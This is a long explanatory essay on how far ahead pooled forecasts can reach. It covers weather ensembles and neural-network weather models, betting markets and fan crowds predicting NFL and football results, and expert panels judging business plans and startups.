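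All of these forecasts reach only a few days ahead, and pooled human forecasts used to lose their value quickly over that range. *An Update on Trends in Skill of Daily Forecasts* compares averages of forecasts made at the State University of New York at Albany from 1977 to 1982 with a forecast based on the climate alone. On a scale where 0% means no better than the climate forecast, the averaged forecast for overnight lows had a skill of 57% one day ahead, 41% at two days, 26% at three and 15% at four.

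### Pooling many runs of a model

Weather services now also make ensemble forecasts, which pool many runs of a single model. Instruments cannot measure every point in the atmosphere, so estimates of its present state are never exact. The service therefore starts the runs from slightly different states, all consistent with the observations, and it may vary the model too. If 30 of 50 runs produce rain, the simplest estimate of the chance of rain is 60%. The average of the runs serves as a point forecast.

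A simple calculation shows what averaging the runs can do. Let v be the variance of the temperature around its seasonal normal. Far enough ahead, a run contains no information about the weather on a particular day, so its temperature and the real one are like two unrelated draws, each with variance v:

- mean squared error of one run = v + v = 2v
- mean squared error of the average of k runs = v + v/k

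With 50 runs the error is 1.02v, about half that of a single run. The averaging formula gives this result when the correlation between the runs' errors is 0.5, and they are correlated only because every run is compared with the same outcome. But forecasting the seasonal normal every day gives an error of v, so once averaging has removed the noise, no information about the particular day remains. At shorter range the runs still have something in common with the real weather, and averaging makes it easier to see. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) cites research from 2015 in which ensembles kept some skill for about 23 days.

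Runs of one model share its faults, so the spread between them can understate the uncertainty. The blend that matched the human rain forecasters reduced this problem by including models from several countries and correcting for bias.

Many newer models are neural networks, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather how the atmosphere changes over a short period, usually 6 to 24 hours. To forecast further ahead, they feed each result back in as the next starting point. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI models outperform the best physics-based models on many common measures, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Leading forecasting centres are putting AI models into operation. These models do less well on unprecedented extremes and reproduce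 small-scale weather poorly.

Forecasters often judge such models by the anomaly correlation, which measures how closely the forecast pattern of departures from normal matches the real one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.6 is the usual threshold for useful skill. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's single forecasts of pressure patterns about five kilometres up stay above 0.6 for 9.3 days.

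Scores based on squared error can overstate the skill of AI models. Training GraphCast to minimise squared error over several days makes its forecasts smoother than real weather, with about 7% less variation at ten days. Smoothing reduces squared error for much the same reason that averaging several model runs does, so a single AI forecast may already have some of the benefit of a pooled one.

### Why is there a limit?

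Two model runs that start from almost the same state drift apart until they are no more alike than the weather on two unrelated days of the same season. If the difference between them doubles every d days, halving the error in the starting state extends the forecast by d days, and cutting it to a tenth extends the forecast by 3.3d days. If nothing else limited forecasts, accurate enough instruments could extend them as far as anyone wanted.

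The butterfly effect, in the strict sense that meteorologists use, means that a forecast would fail after a finite time, however small its initial error. Errors in small, fast features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to the larger scales. Each further improvement in the starting state therefore extends the forecast by less. If the first halving of the error gained two days, the next one day, the next half a day and so on, all the halvings together could never gain more than four days.

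Edward Lorenz set out this idea in 1969, and many people credit him with the estimate that weather is predictable for about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that errors doubled in five days in an early model of the global atmosphere. They extrapolated from that to a limit of about two weeks, long enough for an error to grow sevenfold. Lorenz's 1969 model illustrated how errors spread between scales but left out processes that create and damp large weather systems. He later acknowledged that this made it unsuitable for measuring the real limit.

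Better models have only modestly raised the estimate of how far ahead forecasts can reach. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting the initial error of current operational forecasts to a tenth would extend skill in the mid-latitudes to about 15 days. Other researchers ran detailed models from almost identical starting states and found that the differences between runs levelled off after about 17 days in the mid-latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. These experiments treat the model as perfect, so they measure how fast small differences grow in the model, which may not match how fast they grow in the real atmosphere.

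### Starting states chosen in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether any starting state would let GraphCast follow the weather that actually occurred. They used the known outcome to search for one.

The researchers began with the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given time in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data, and made a two-day forecast. They compared it with what had happened, calculated how a small change to each starting value would affect the error, and adjusted all the values slightly to reduce it. After up to 100 rounds of this, they lengthened the forecast by three days and repeated the process, continuing until it covered 14 days. They did this for 732 starting times, two for every day of the year. For 61 of the dates, they used more precise arithmetic and extended the forecast to 32 days.

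At ten days, the adjusted starting states reduced the mean squared error by 86% on average. The search succeeded in every case, with reductions between 77% and 91%. In the longer fits, a 15-day forecast was about as accurate as an ordinary five-day GraphCast forecast. Useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and skill remained statistically detectable for 33 days. The table compares these results with the other estimates, which differ partly because they measure different things.

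| Reach | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| About 9 days | Useful skill of single forecasts by Pangu-Weather |
| About 15 days | Skill in the mid-latitudes if initial errors were a tenth of their present size |
| 17 days, or over 20 in the tropics | Time for near-identical runs of a detailed model to drift fully apart |
| About 23 days | Some remaining skill in ensemble forecasts |
| 27.5 days | Useful skill of GraphCast from starting states chosen in hindsight |
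| 33 days | Detectable skill of GraphCast from the same states |

The adjusted starting states might steer GraphCast towards the known outcome without describing the real atmosphere any better. In a chaotic model, small changes at the start have large effects later, which makes forecasting hard but also makes it easier for someone who knows the outcome to steer the model towards it.

Some evidence counts against that reading. The search could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as it had to match over 32 days, so it could not simply store the answer in them. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in starting states. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, the large overturning of air between the equator and the subtropics. Other studies suggest the standard reconstruction makes this circulation too weak. Repeating 12 cases with a different reconstruction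 worked at least as well.

The 14-day fits also beat ordinary forecasts until about day 30, although the search used no weather after day 14. Part of this advantage comes from the two weeks of later information used in the fit. A forecast that matches the weather on day 14 has skill on day 20 that is partly that of an ordinary six-day forecast started on day 14.

The adjusted starting states gave mixed results in a second model, Pangu-Weather. They reduced the error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and made some Pangu-Weather forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather could not use all the adjusted information, because it takes in one starting time instead of two and has no input for vertical air movement. But Vonich and Hakim also conclude that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The 21% reduction is evidence that the search found some real errors in the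 starting states, though this evidence comes from four-day forecasts, not month-long ones.

If the month-long skill does reflect the atmosphere, the limit in principle for predicting large weather patterns is well beyond two weeks. The study provides no evidence about small features, which GraphCast's grid of roughly 100 kilometres does not resolve. The practical limit has not changed, because no one can fit a starting state to weather that has yet to happen, and the adjustments offer little that forecasters could reuse. Adding the average adjustment to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, and most of the adjustments differed greatly from one day to the next. A predictability limit depends on the information available at the time, so the adjusted states show what forecasters might achieve with much better information than is obtainable today.

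### Do AI models leave out the butterfly effect?

GraphCast may also understate how quickly small errors grow. When Vonich and Hakim started it from nearly identical states, the differences between the forecasts grew steadily, doubling about once a day, without the initial burst of growth seen in detailed physics-based models. Other AI models behave the same way, so they are chaotic but lack the butterfly effect in the strict sense.

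Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced this to the training data, which record the atmosphere at widely spaced points and times and leave out the small, fast features where errors grow quickest. Their first clue was that AI models can run backwards. A network they trained to predict earlier weather from later weather kept useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. A physics-based model fails almost at once when run backwards, because it would have to recreate detail that friction and mixing destroy, so tiny errors grow rapidly. A network that can run backwards must have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

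To test the explanation, the researchers used a simple mathematical system in which 8 slow variables, standing for large-scale weather, interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on data with different amounts of detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on the full data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. According to the researchers, a network trained on coarse data learns the average influence of the fast variables without having to predict them, and so avoids their errors.

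Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. It has four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shrinks from 24 hours to one, something like the butterfly effect appears, and the period of useful skill falls from 9.3 days to 2.0. Part of that fall could simply come from the one-hour version feeding its own errors back in 24 times as often. The experiment with 12 networks is stronger evidence because it also varied the networks' input variables separately from the time step.

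AI models' lack of a butterfly effect seems to be an advantage in practical forecasting, at least for large-scale patterns. It also does little harm to ensembles at present, because AI and physics-based runs spread apart at similar rates when their starting states differ by a fairly large amount. When the differences are very small, the AI runs stay together for longer, perhaps longer than the real atmosphere would allow, so an AI ensemble could overstate how much a large improvement in observations would help.

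The two studies support different conclusions about how far ahead weather can be predicted in principle. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason to distrust any estimate that relies on how slowly errors grow in an AI model. Vonich and Hakim anticipate this objection, noting that they checked their forecasts against real weather, not another run of the model. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly, in which case AI models lose little by leaving them out. They also propose trying the adjusted starting states in traditional physics-based models, which do include the rapid growth of small errors. If the extra skill persisted there, it would be much harder to attribute to GraphCast. If it disappeared, the cause could be either the butterfly effect or a mismatch between the states and the new model's own faults.

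## How often do pooled sports predictions pick the winner?

Pooled forecasts pick the winner in about two-thirds of American football games, and in just over half of English Premier League matches, where a draw counts as a miss. Researchers can rerun a model of the atmosphere from slightly different starting conditions, but nobody can replay a match that way, so it is harder to work out how much better sports forecasts could be. Sport is still a useful test of pooling because leagues produce thousands of games with clear results, usually within days of the forecast, and betting prices combine the opinions of many people who lose money when they are wrong.

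### From odds to probabilities

American bookmakers do not usually quote decimal odds, so finding the inverse of a price takes an extra step. At +250, a winning $100 bet returns the stake plus $250 in profit, so the inverse is 100/350, or 28.6%. At −300, a bettor must risk $300 to earn $100, so the inverse is 300/400, or 75%. The two add up to 103.6%, and dividing each by this total removes the bookmaker's margin, leaving chances of 27.6% and 72.4%. This calculation assumes that the margin inflates both teams' chances by the same proportion. Some analysts prefer formulas that divide the margin differently, such as the Shin method.

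Many American bets are on the point spread, which is roughly the expected margin of victory. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) converted spreads into chances of winning by fitting a curve to 7,152 National Football League (NFL) games from 1978 to 2008. In 494 games that had both a spread and ordinary odds, these chances had a correlation of 0.99 with the chances implied by the odds.

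### Markets, fans and simple formulas

Goel and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting NFL games. Two were betting markets: the Las Vegas bookmakers and TradeSports, an online exchange whose members traded contracts with each other.

Two were polls of fans. For the first, 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, estimated each team's chances during 15 weeks of the 2008 season. They were paid three cents a forecast, and the researchers averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. The other came from ProbabilitySports, an online contest with cash prizes. Its players made 1.4 million forecasts of 2,017 games from 2000 to 2007.

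The last two were simple formulas. The baseline gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, whoever was playing. The win-loss formula adjusted this for recent results:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's share of wins − visitors' share of wins)/2

Each share covers the team's last 16 games. If the home team has won 12 of its 16 and the visitors 6 of theirs, the formula gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.375)/2, or about 77%.

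The researchers made a similar comparison for 19,633 Major League Baseball games, using a baseline of 54% and each team's last 162 games. In the table, calibration error is the square root of the reliability term in Murphy's formula, discrimination is the square root of the resolution term, and the last column is the square root of the Brier score.

| Sport | Forecast | Calibration error | Discrimination | Root mean squared error |
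|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Las Vegas | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Football | TradeSports | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Football | ProbabilitySports | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Football | Win-loss formula | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Football | Mechanical Turk | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Football | Baseline | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Baseball | Las Vegas | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Baseball | Win-loss formula | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
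| Baseball | Baseline | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The markets did best, but only slightly. Their Brier score for football was about 0.21, compared with 0.22 for the polls and the win-loss formula and 0.24 for the baseline. The resolution of the Vegas forecasts was about 0.03 (0.17 squared), and the uncertainty term was 0.24 (0.58 × 0.42). The combined knowledge of bookmakers and bettors therefore removed only about an eighth of the uncertainty in football, and it removed about a thirtieth in baseball.

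The Mechanical Turk poll's apparently poor calibration may be due to chance, because the poll covered only about 200 games. If its forecasts fell into about ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated poll would show an error of roughly 0.1 by chance.

Forecasts of the winning margin gave the same ranking. The markets' root mean squared error was 13.3 points, and the error was 0.1 points higher for ProbabilitySports, 0.4 higher for the win-loss formula and 1.2 higher for the baseline. Goel and colleagues also corrected the Vegas spread for the teams involved, in case the market consistently overrated some of them, but the corrected forecasts were no more accurate.

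The gaps are small partly because NFL rules, such as the cap on team salaries, keep teams close in strength. The baseline is badly wrong only when one team is much stronger, and such games are uncommon. In games between a team with at least nine wins in its last 16 and one with at least nine losses, the baseline's error rose to 15.1 points. The win-loss formula's error was 13.5 points and the Vegas market's was 13.2, so the market was still only slightly more accurate than the formula.

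In the study's third test, on the opening revenue of 97 films, the baseline's error was 1.90 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.65 for a prediction market and 0.69 for a formula based on the number of screens and web searches. A simple formula came close to the market in both films and sport. But films differ so much from one another that knowing a little about each one removes most of the error, while in sport it removes hardly any.

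### How a crowd of fans improves with size

The ProbabilitySports contest awarded 100 − 400 × (error)² points per game, where the error is the gap between the chance a player gave a team and the result (1 if the team won, 0 if it did not). A player who said 50% always scored 0. One who gave a team an 80% chance scored 84 if it won and −156 if it did not.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions*, Dani, Madani and colleagues (2012) analysed forecasts for 1,319 NFL games from the 2000 to 2004 seasons. The median forecaster's total score was negative in every season, between −275 and −684, and more than half the forecasters would have done better by entering 50% for every game. Yet the average of all their forecasts scored about 3,000 points a season, or 12 a game, which corresponds to a Brier score of 0.22.

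*How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, by Reeves and Pennock, reports that in the 2004 contest the average score was well below zero for single players, negative for random pairs, and positive for groups of three or more. Of the 2,231 players, 16% beat the average group of five, 5% beat the average group of ten, and six beat the whole crowd. Adding the first few players to a group improved its score the most, as the averaging formula implies.

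Part of the private error probably came from the prizes. *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2005) notes that only the top few players won anything, which rewards gambling on extreme forecasts. Gambles on opposite teams tend to cancel in an average. Chen and colleagues found that, for 210 games in 2003, the pooled forecasts of 1,966 contestants were as accurate as the noon prices on game day at two exchanges, one using real money and the other virtual money.

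The crowd's favourite lost about 35% of the time. Dani and colleagues tried many other ways of combining the forecasts, including several machine learning methods, and found no evidence that any picked more winners than the simple average. They also calculated that someone who gave the crowd's favourite a 65% chance in every game would score about 2,250 points a season. So three-quarters of the crowd's score came from picking the favourite, and the rest came from judging which favourites were stronger.

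### Votes on 256 games

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, tested whether a different kind of vote could do better. Each week of the 2017 season, they recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk to pick the winner of every game, rate their confidence and estimate what percentage of the others would agree. The main analysis used only the 12 to 33 people a week who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable".

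The "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the answer that more people give than the group expects. In an earlier study, participants were asked whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state, and 68% wrongly said "yes". The group's estimates implied that 89% would say "yes", because people who knew the right answer also knew that most others would get it wrong. "Yes" was less popular than expected, so the rule correctly chose "no". In one NFL game, only 42% of participants picked Seattle to beat Philadelphia, but that was more than the group expected, so the rule chose Seattle, which won.

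The researchers compared this rule with ordinary majority votes, a vote weighted by confidence, and an Elo rating, which rises when a team wins and falls when it loses. A tie between the two teams counts as half a correct pick.

| Method | Correct picks out of 256 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular rule | 174 | 68.0% |
| Majority of knowledgeable participants | 172.5 | 67.4% |
| Majority of 94 media experts | 172.5 | 67.4% |
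| Participants' picks weighted by confidence | 166 | 64.8% |
| Elo rating | 164.5 | 64.3% |

Most of the media experts got between 155 and 175 games right, so a majority vote matched or beat the large majority of them. The differences between the methods are too small to rank them. If Elo's ties count as errors, the surprisingly popular rule was right and Elo wrong in 54 games, while Elo was right and the rule wrong in 42. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four.

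Lee and colleagues describe their results as exploratory, partly because they decided to focus on the most knowledgeable participants after looking at the data. When they used all 100 people each week, the rule did much worse and fell to the middle of the range for individual media experts.

The votes were also a poor guide to the favourite's chance of winning. The media experts were usually close to unanimous, but the researchers estimate that even a unanimous choice won only about 80% of the time. The Elo rating picked fewer winners but was extremely well calibrated, and it rarely gave a team more than an 80% chance.

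### Is there a ceiling on accuracy?

College basketball in the United States should be easier to forecast than the NFL, because its 300 or more leading teams differ greatly in money and talent. In *Predicting NCAAB match outcomes using ML techniques*, Shi, Moorthy and Zimmermann (2013) trained several kinds of machine learning model and tested them on five seasons of over 5,000 games each. Their best models picked the winner in about 73% of games in their best season. The best ranking systems by other analysts reached 74–75%, and the researchers suggested a "glass ceiling" at about that level. Always picking the home team was right 62–64% of the time.

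The best results in studies of other sports were similar, ranging from 74% for professional basketball to 79% for American football. The 79% is far above the 65–68% in the two large sets of NFL forecasts, so it may come from an unusually easy set of games.

In a simple model of how chance limits prediction, a coin toss settles a share c of games and the stronger team wins the rest. The highest accuracy a forecaster can expect is then 1 − c/2, reached by always picking the stronger team. *Exploring chance in NCAA basketball* (Zimmermann, 2015) describes two studies that simulated leagues with different values of c and looked for the closest match to real win-loss records. The best match for the NFL was 52.5%, which implies a ceiling of about 74%. For the National Hockey League it was 76%, which implies 62%. A league in which the stronger team had a 74% chance in every game would produce the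 same records as the NFL, so the result doesn't mean that half of NFL games are coin tosses.

Zimmermann argues that this method does not suit college basketball, because it assumes every team faces a representative mix of opponents, while college teams fill their schedules with easy games. For the 2008 season, two ways of matching the simulation to the real records gave ceilings of 79% and 74%, and neither simulated league looked much like the real one.

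He instead had a computer group teams with similar playing statistics, then counted how often teams in each group beat teams in each of the others, at home and away. In 2008, for example, teams in one group won 232 of their 280 home games against teams in another. Always picking the home team in those games would be right 83% of the time, equivalent to c = 34%. Combining all the pairings gave accuracy ceilings of 71–75% for the 2008 to 2013 seasons, or 73–76% after he chose the groupings that best reproduced the real records.

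Existing forecasts were close to these ceilings, and in 2012 one well-known system beat the first estimate, 73.1% to 72.6%. The estimates depend on how the analyst sorts the teams, so they are not true limits. The method treats all teams in a group as equally strong, so it counts any real difference between them as chance. Zimmermann accepts that forecasters with more information, such as players' experience, could exceed his figures.

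### Luck in league tables

Chance also affects final standings. Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, analysed 1,503 seasons of basketball, volleyball, football and handball in 198 leagues. For each season they compared the variance of the teams' final points with the variance that would be expected if all the teams were equally good:

skill coefficient = (actual variance − variance from luck)/actual variance

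Suppose each team plays 38 games, there are no draws and home sides win 60% of the time. If the teams were equal, their win totals would have a variance of 38 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 9.1. If the actual variance is 36, the coefficient is 0.75. A value near 0 means that luck and home advantage could explain all the variation in wins.

All the basketball seasons and over 99% of the volleyball seasons showed more variation than luck would produce, but 7% of football seasons and 18% of handball seasons did not. Aoki and colleagues wrongly suggest in their introduction that most handball leagues look random. They then repeatedly removed the team furthest from the average until luck could explain the rest of the table. They had to remove about three of the 20 teams in Spain's top football league, usually including Real Madrid and Barcelona, and about five in the English Premier League.

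That does not show that the remaining teams are equally good. Removing the most extreme teams reduces the variance in any league, even one where luck alone produced the extremes. A test on fewer teams is also less likely to detect real differences.

A league table can reflect skill even when single games are hard to predict. Basketball had the highest skill coefficients of the four sports, yet Aoki and colleagues estimate that the weaker team wins 36% of games in the National Basketball Association, and 45% of those it plays at home. Much of the luck averages out over a long season, just as errors that forecasters don't share average out in a panel.

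### Does the limit come from the sport or from the data?

*Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) compares ways of predicting 2,048 Premier League matches from 2010 to 2015. The result that the bookmaker Bet365 rated most likely occurred in 54.1% of matches. Picking the home team every time was right in 46.1%. The paper's best model, which used past results, home advantage and whether a team had just joined the league, was right in 52.8%.

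Draws explain some of the low figure, because odds hardly ever make a draw the most likely result. In Brazil's top football league, about a quarter of matches are draws. If the same was true in England, Bet365's favourites won about 72% of the matches that had a winner, which is not far below the ceiling for college basketball.

Király and Qian consider several explanations for the remaining errors. Their models may lack important data, the teams may be nearly equal in skill, or luck may matter a great deal in football. They regard the betting odds as evidence against the missing-data explanation. Bookmakers can use information about players and injuries that the models left out, and they lose money if their customers forecast better than they do. Yet Bet365 was right only 1.3 percentage points more often than the best model.

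*Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets*, an analysis of all 285 NFL games in the 2025 season, reports a Brier score of 0.210 for the average of seven bookmakers. The Las Vegas market scored about the same over the three decades to 2008. A single season's score could easily be 0.01 too high or too low, but there is no sign that years of richer statistics have made NFL games much easier to predict.

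This evidence is not conclusive, because bookmakers and bettors may all lack the same information or share a bias. Data Colada, for example, describes a tendency of naive gamblers to back favourites against the spread. The limit also changes as news arrives, as it did with the team sheets in the earlier football example. Before Houston played at Baltimore in 2025, its chance of winning on the prediction market Polymarket rose from 20.5% to 53.5%, while the bookmakers' spread moved from favouring Baltimore by 9.5 points to favouring Houston by about 3. Houston won. The analysis attributes most large shifts towards the visiting team to injury news.

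When teams are more evenly matched, even a forecaster who knows every team's true chance of winning picks fewer winners. If a league makes its teams more equal and the favourites' average chance of winning falls from 80% to 60%, the share of winners this forecaster picks also falls, on average, from 80% to 60%.

Low scores have a similar effect. Aoki and colleagues found an average of 2.62 goals per football match. If one side averages 1.6 goals and the other 1.0, and goals come at random times, the stronger side wins only 51% of the time and draws 25%. If both sides scored ten times as often, the stronger side would win about 86% of the time. Basketball gives the better team many more chances to pull ahead, which may be why the weaker team is less likely to win in basketball than in football.

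Much of the limit on accuracy therefore probably comes from the sport itself. The studies do not establish exactly where that limit is, because each estimate depends on judging how strong the teams really were.

### How many games does it take to tell forecasters apart?

If most of the error is unavoidable, differences in skill are hard to see. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) calculates how many questions it takes to detect them. Suppose every event has a true 50% chance, and one forecaster always says 50% while another always says 60%. The ten-point error adds only 0.01 to the second forecaster's average Brier score, but luck moves the difference between their scores on each question by about 0.10 either way.

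Over N questions, the effect of luck on the average score shrinks to 0.10/√N. After 100 questions it is 0.01, as large as the difference in skill, so the worse forecaster still has about a 16% chance of winning. After 400 questions, that chance is about 2%. If the worse forecaster were off by only five points, it would take 1,600 questions, or more than five NFL seasons, for the chance to fall that low.

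MacKay offers a rule of thumb for comparing two real forecasters, whose true errors are unknown. If their forecasts typically differ by d, a gap between their average scores is convincing only if it exceeds about 2d/√N, where N is the number of questions. For forecasts that differ by ten percentage points over 100 questions, the gap must exceed about 0.02.

MacKay won his department's contest to predict the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup by a margin of 0.002, and concludes that he was probably lucky. The runner-up submitted probabilities calculated from bookmakers' odds. Some of the six people who beat the whole ProbabilitySports crowd in 2004 may have been lucky too.

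The same problem affects comparisons between bookmakers and the new prediction markets, which have become large sports-betting businesses. Sport makes up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, one of the two biggest prediction markets, according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that during the 2026 World Cup, Kalshi's app had more daily users than either DraftKings or FanDuel, the leading American sports-gambling apps.

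Two studies of the same 285 NFL games reached opposite conclusions about whether prediction markets or bookmakers are more accurate. Cotti (2026), in *Prediction Markets vs. Sportsbooks*, found Kalshi slightly more accurate than DraftKings, though the gap was small and only marginally significant. *Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets* found the average of seven bookmakers more accurate than Polymarket, with a score of 0.210 against 0.222 (lower is better). Polymarket handled $1.14 billion in trades on these games but did no better than the broadcaster ESPN's free forecasts, which also scored 0.222.

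Polymarket's forecasts differed from ESPN's by ten points on average. If they differed from the bookmakers' by the same amount, MacKay's rule would require a gap of about 0.012 over 285 games, which is almost exactly the gap the analysis found. The comparison may also favour the bookmakers, because their final odds were set just before kick-off, while Polymarket's trading began weeks earlier.

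## Can panels of judges and investors tell which new ventures will succeed?

Panels sometimes do better than chance, but most of the ventures they choose still fail. Picking successful ventures is harder than picking the winner of a football match, because very few become large successes.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ventures will succeed, and that a panel picks 100 ventures, including 10 of those 20. Its recall, the share of all successes that it picks, is 50%. Its precision, the share of its picks that succeed, is 10%. That is five times the base rate of 2%, so the panel has considerable skill even though 90 of its picks fail.

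Ordinary measures of accuracy don't reflect this skill well. The panel is wrong about 100 ventures: the 90 picks that fail and the ten successes it misses. Someone who rejected every venture would be wrong about only 20. The skill hardly affects the Brier score either. A panel that gave each of its picks a 10% chance and every other venture a 1.1% chance would score 0.0189, compared with 0.0196 for someone who gave every venture 2%. Researchers therefore often report precision and recall, or test whether ventures with higher ratings did better on average.

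### Business plans in Nigeria and Ghana

In 2011 almost 24,000 Nigerians aged 40 or under entered YouWiN!, the world's largest business plan competition. The organisers offered four days of training to the 6,000 who did best in a basic scoring, and then received 4,517 plans. Twenty business experts marked the plans out of 100 on ten criteria, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each plan. The 1,200 winners received grants averaging almost $50,000. The organisers chose 480 of them for their high scores and drew the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

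In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone compared the scores with the results of 2,128 firms three years later. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grants themselves helped firms to grow. Among non-winners, firms with higher scores had slightly worse survival, employment, sales and profits, though none of these relationships was statistically significant. The scores and whether the business already existed together explained less than 4% of the variation in any outcome. Among winners, firms with higher scores employed more people, but the scores explained only about 2% of the variation in employment, and the relationship was no longer significant after adjusting for grant size.

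Each plan seems to have had only one marker, so the study tests individual experts more than pooled opinions. An independent team re-marked 204 of the plans, and its average score was within 0.4 points of the original average. But markers can agree on average while disagreeing about individual plans, so this does not show how much private error the scores contained. Such error would weaken a real link between scores and success, but it would probably not hide a strong one in a sample this large.

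One of the ten criteria, the owner's ability to manage, predicted success better than the total. Among non-winners, the mark for this criterion predicted all four outcomes, even after a correction for the number of criteria tested, but it predicted none of them among winners. The mark for the judge's overall impression did not predict success in either group.

McKenzie and Sansone also tested two simple statistical models from earlier economics research, which used facts such as the owner's age, sex and score on a test of abstract reasoning, and three machine learning methods that could draw on 566 facts about each applicant. They fitted every method to 80% of the firms and tested it on the rest. Predicting that every non-winner would still be in business was right 58.8% of the time, and predictions from the judges' scores did no better. Predictions from the reasoning test alone were right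 67.1% of the time, as were those from the better of the two economists' models. The machine learning methods were right 60.2% to 66.2% of the time. Combining the machine learning forecasts with each other or with the judges' scores did not substantially improve accuracy.

The methods did a little better at finding the very best firms. McKenzie and Sansone used each one to predict which firms would finish in the top tenth by employment or profits. The judges' scores identified 13–16% of the firms that did, compared with 10% for random picks and typically about 20% for the models. Each test group had only about 21 such firms, so one more correct pick would have raised a method's result by about five percentage points. On a World Bank blog, McKenzie argues that the findings support choosing winners by lottery in competitions like this one.

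Fafchamps and Woodruff (2014), in *Identifying Gazelles*, got better results from panels of three or four judges in Ghana. Each entrant ran a firm with two to 20 employees, wrote a plan of six to eight pages and defended it before a panel. The firms the panels ranked higher grew faster over the next two years. A survey of the owners, which included tests of reasoning and numeracy, explained more of the differences in growth than the panels' rankings did. But the rankings still predicted growth after adjusting for the survey answers, so the judges had noticed something the survey missed.

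Management training is unlikely to explain why the rankings predicted growth. Higher-ranked owners had a better chance of receiving it, but Fafchamps and Woodruff found no positive effect of the training on growth.

The Ghanaian judges may have done better because each panel pooled several opinions, because they met the owners, or because the firms were easier to judge. According to McKenzie and Sansone, the firms had been in business for nine years on average, and Fafchamps and Woodruff could use their past sales and profits. Their models explained 14% of the variation in profits, 23% in sales and 46% in employment. Similar models explained less than 15% of the variation in each outcome among the Nigerian non-winners, most of whom were trying to start a new firm and had no past results.

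### A hundred mentors at MIT

A much larger panel assesses ventures at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to entrepreneurs connected with the university. Staff write a short, standardised summary of each new venture and send it to all the active mentors, more than 100 on average. Each mentor says whether they would like to work with the venture. Mentors express interest in fewer than 5% of the ventures they review, and the median venture attracts interest from six mentors.

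Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (*Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, 2015) used the mentors' interest as the panel's rating of 652 ventures that joined from 2005 to 2012. Of these ventures, 22.4% went on to earn regular revenue from selling their product or service. Ventures that drew interest one standard deviation above average had about a 26% chance of doing so, 3.8 percentage points higher.

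Ratings from so many people should contain little private error, but a count of interested mentors is a coarse measure. If 120 mentors decided independently and each had a 5% chance of being interested, the count would usually fall between two and eleven by chance. A fuller rating from each mentor might therefore have predicted success better.

In the 2020 version of their study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, Scott and colleagues analysed evaluations of 537 ventures by 251 experts. The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile services, or business software. A small sample does not obviously explain that failure, because the 2015 data included more ventures in consumer products and software (384) than in the other group (221).

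The difference may arise because a short summary can describe the technology behind a medical device, while a phone app's success may depend on tastes and how well the team responds to them, which are harder to summarize. In the 2015 analysis, the mentors' interest was especially informative about ventures that grew out of academic research or had applied for legal protection of their inventions.

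Scott and colleagues also found that much of the predictive power came from mentors with little or no experience in the venture's industry. This does not mean that specialists judge worse, since each venture had few of them among its mentors and their individual errors therefore averaged out less when their interest was combined.

### Disagreement within panels

Judges often disagree about the same venture. Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, analysed 67 competitions in which 1,054 judges scored 2,650 startups from 1 to 7. Every startup had at least three judges, and the median was five per round. Differences between judges of the same startup accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and differences between the startups' averages accounted for the other 38%. Agreement among judges was 0.13 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1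 means perfect agreement.

Startups with higher average scores were more successful. But among startups with the same average, those the judges disagreed about more did better. A 20% increase in disagreement, measured by the standard deviation of the judges' scores, was associated with a third more funding, a 2% higher estimated probability of a sale or stock market listing, and a 2.5% higher likelihood of at least $1 million in yearly revenue. An average doesn't show this disagreement, since scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as 2, 2, 3, 6 and 7.

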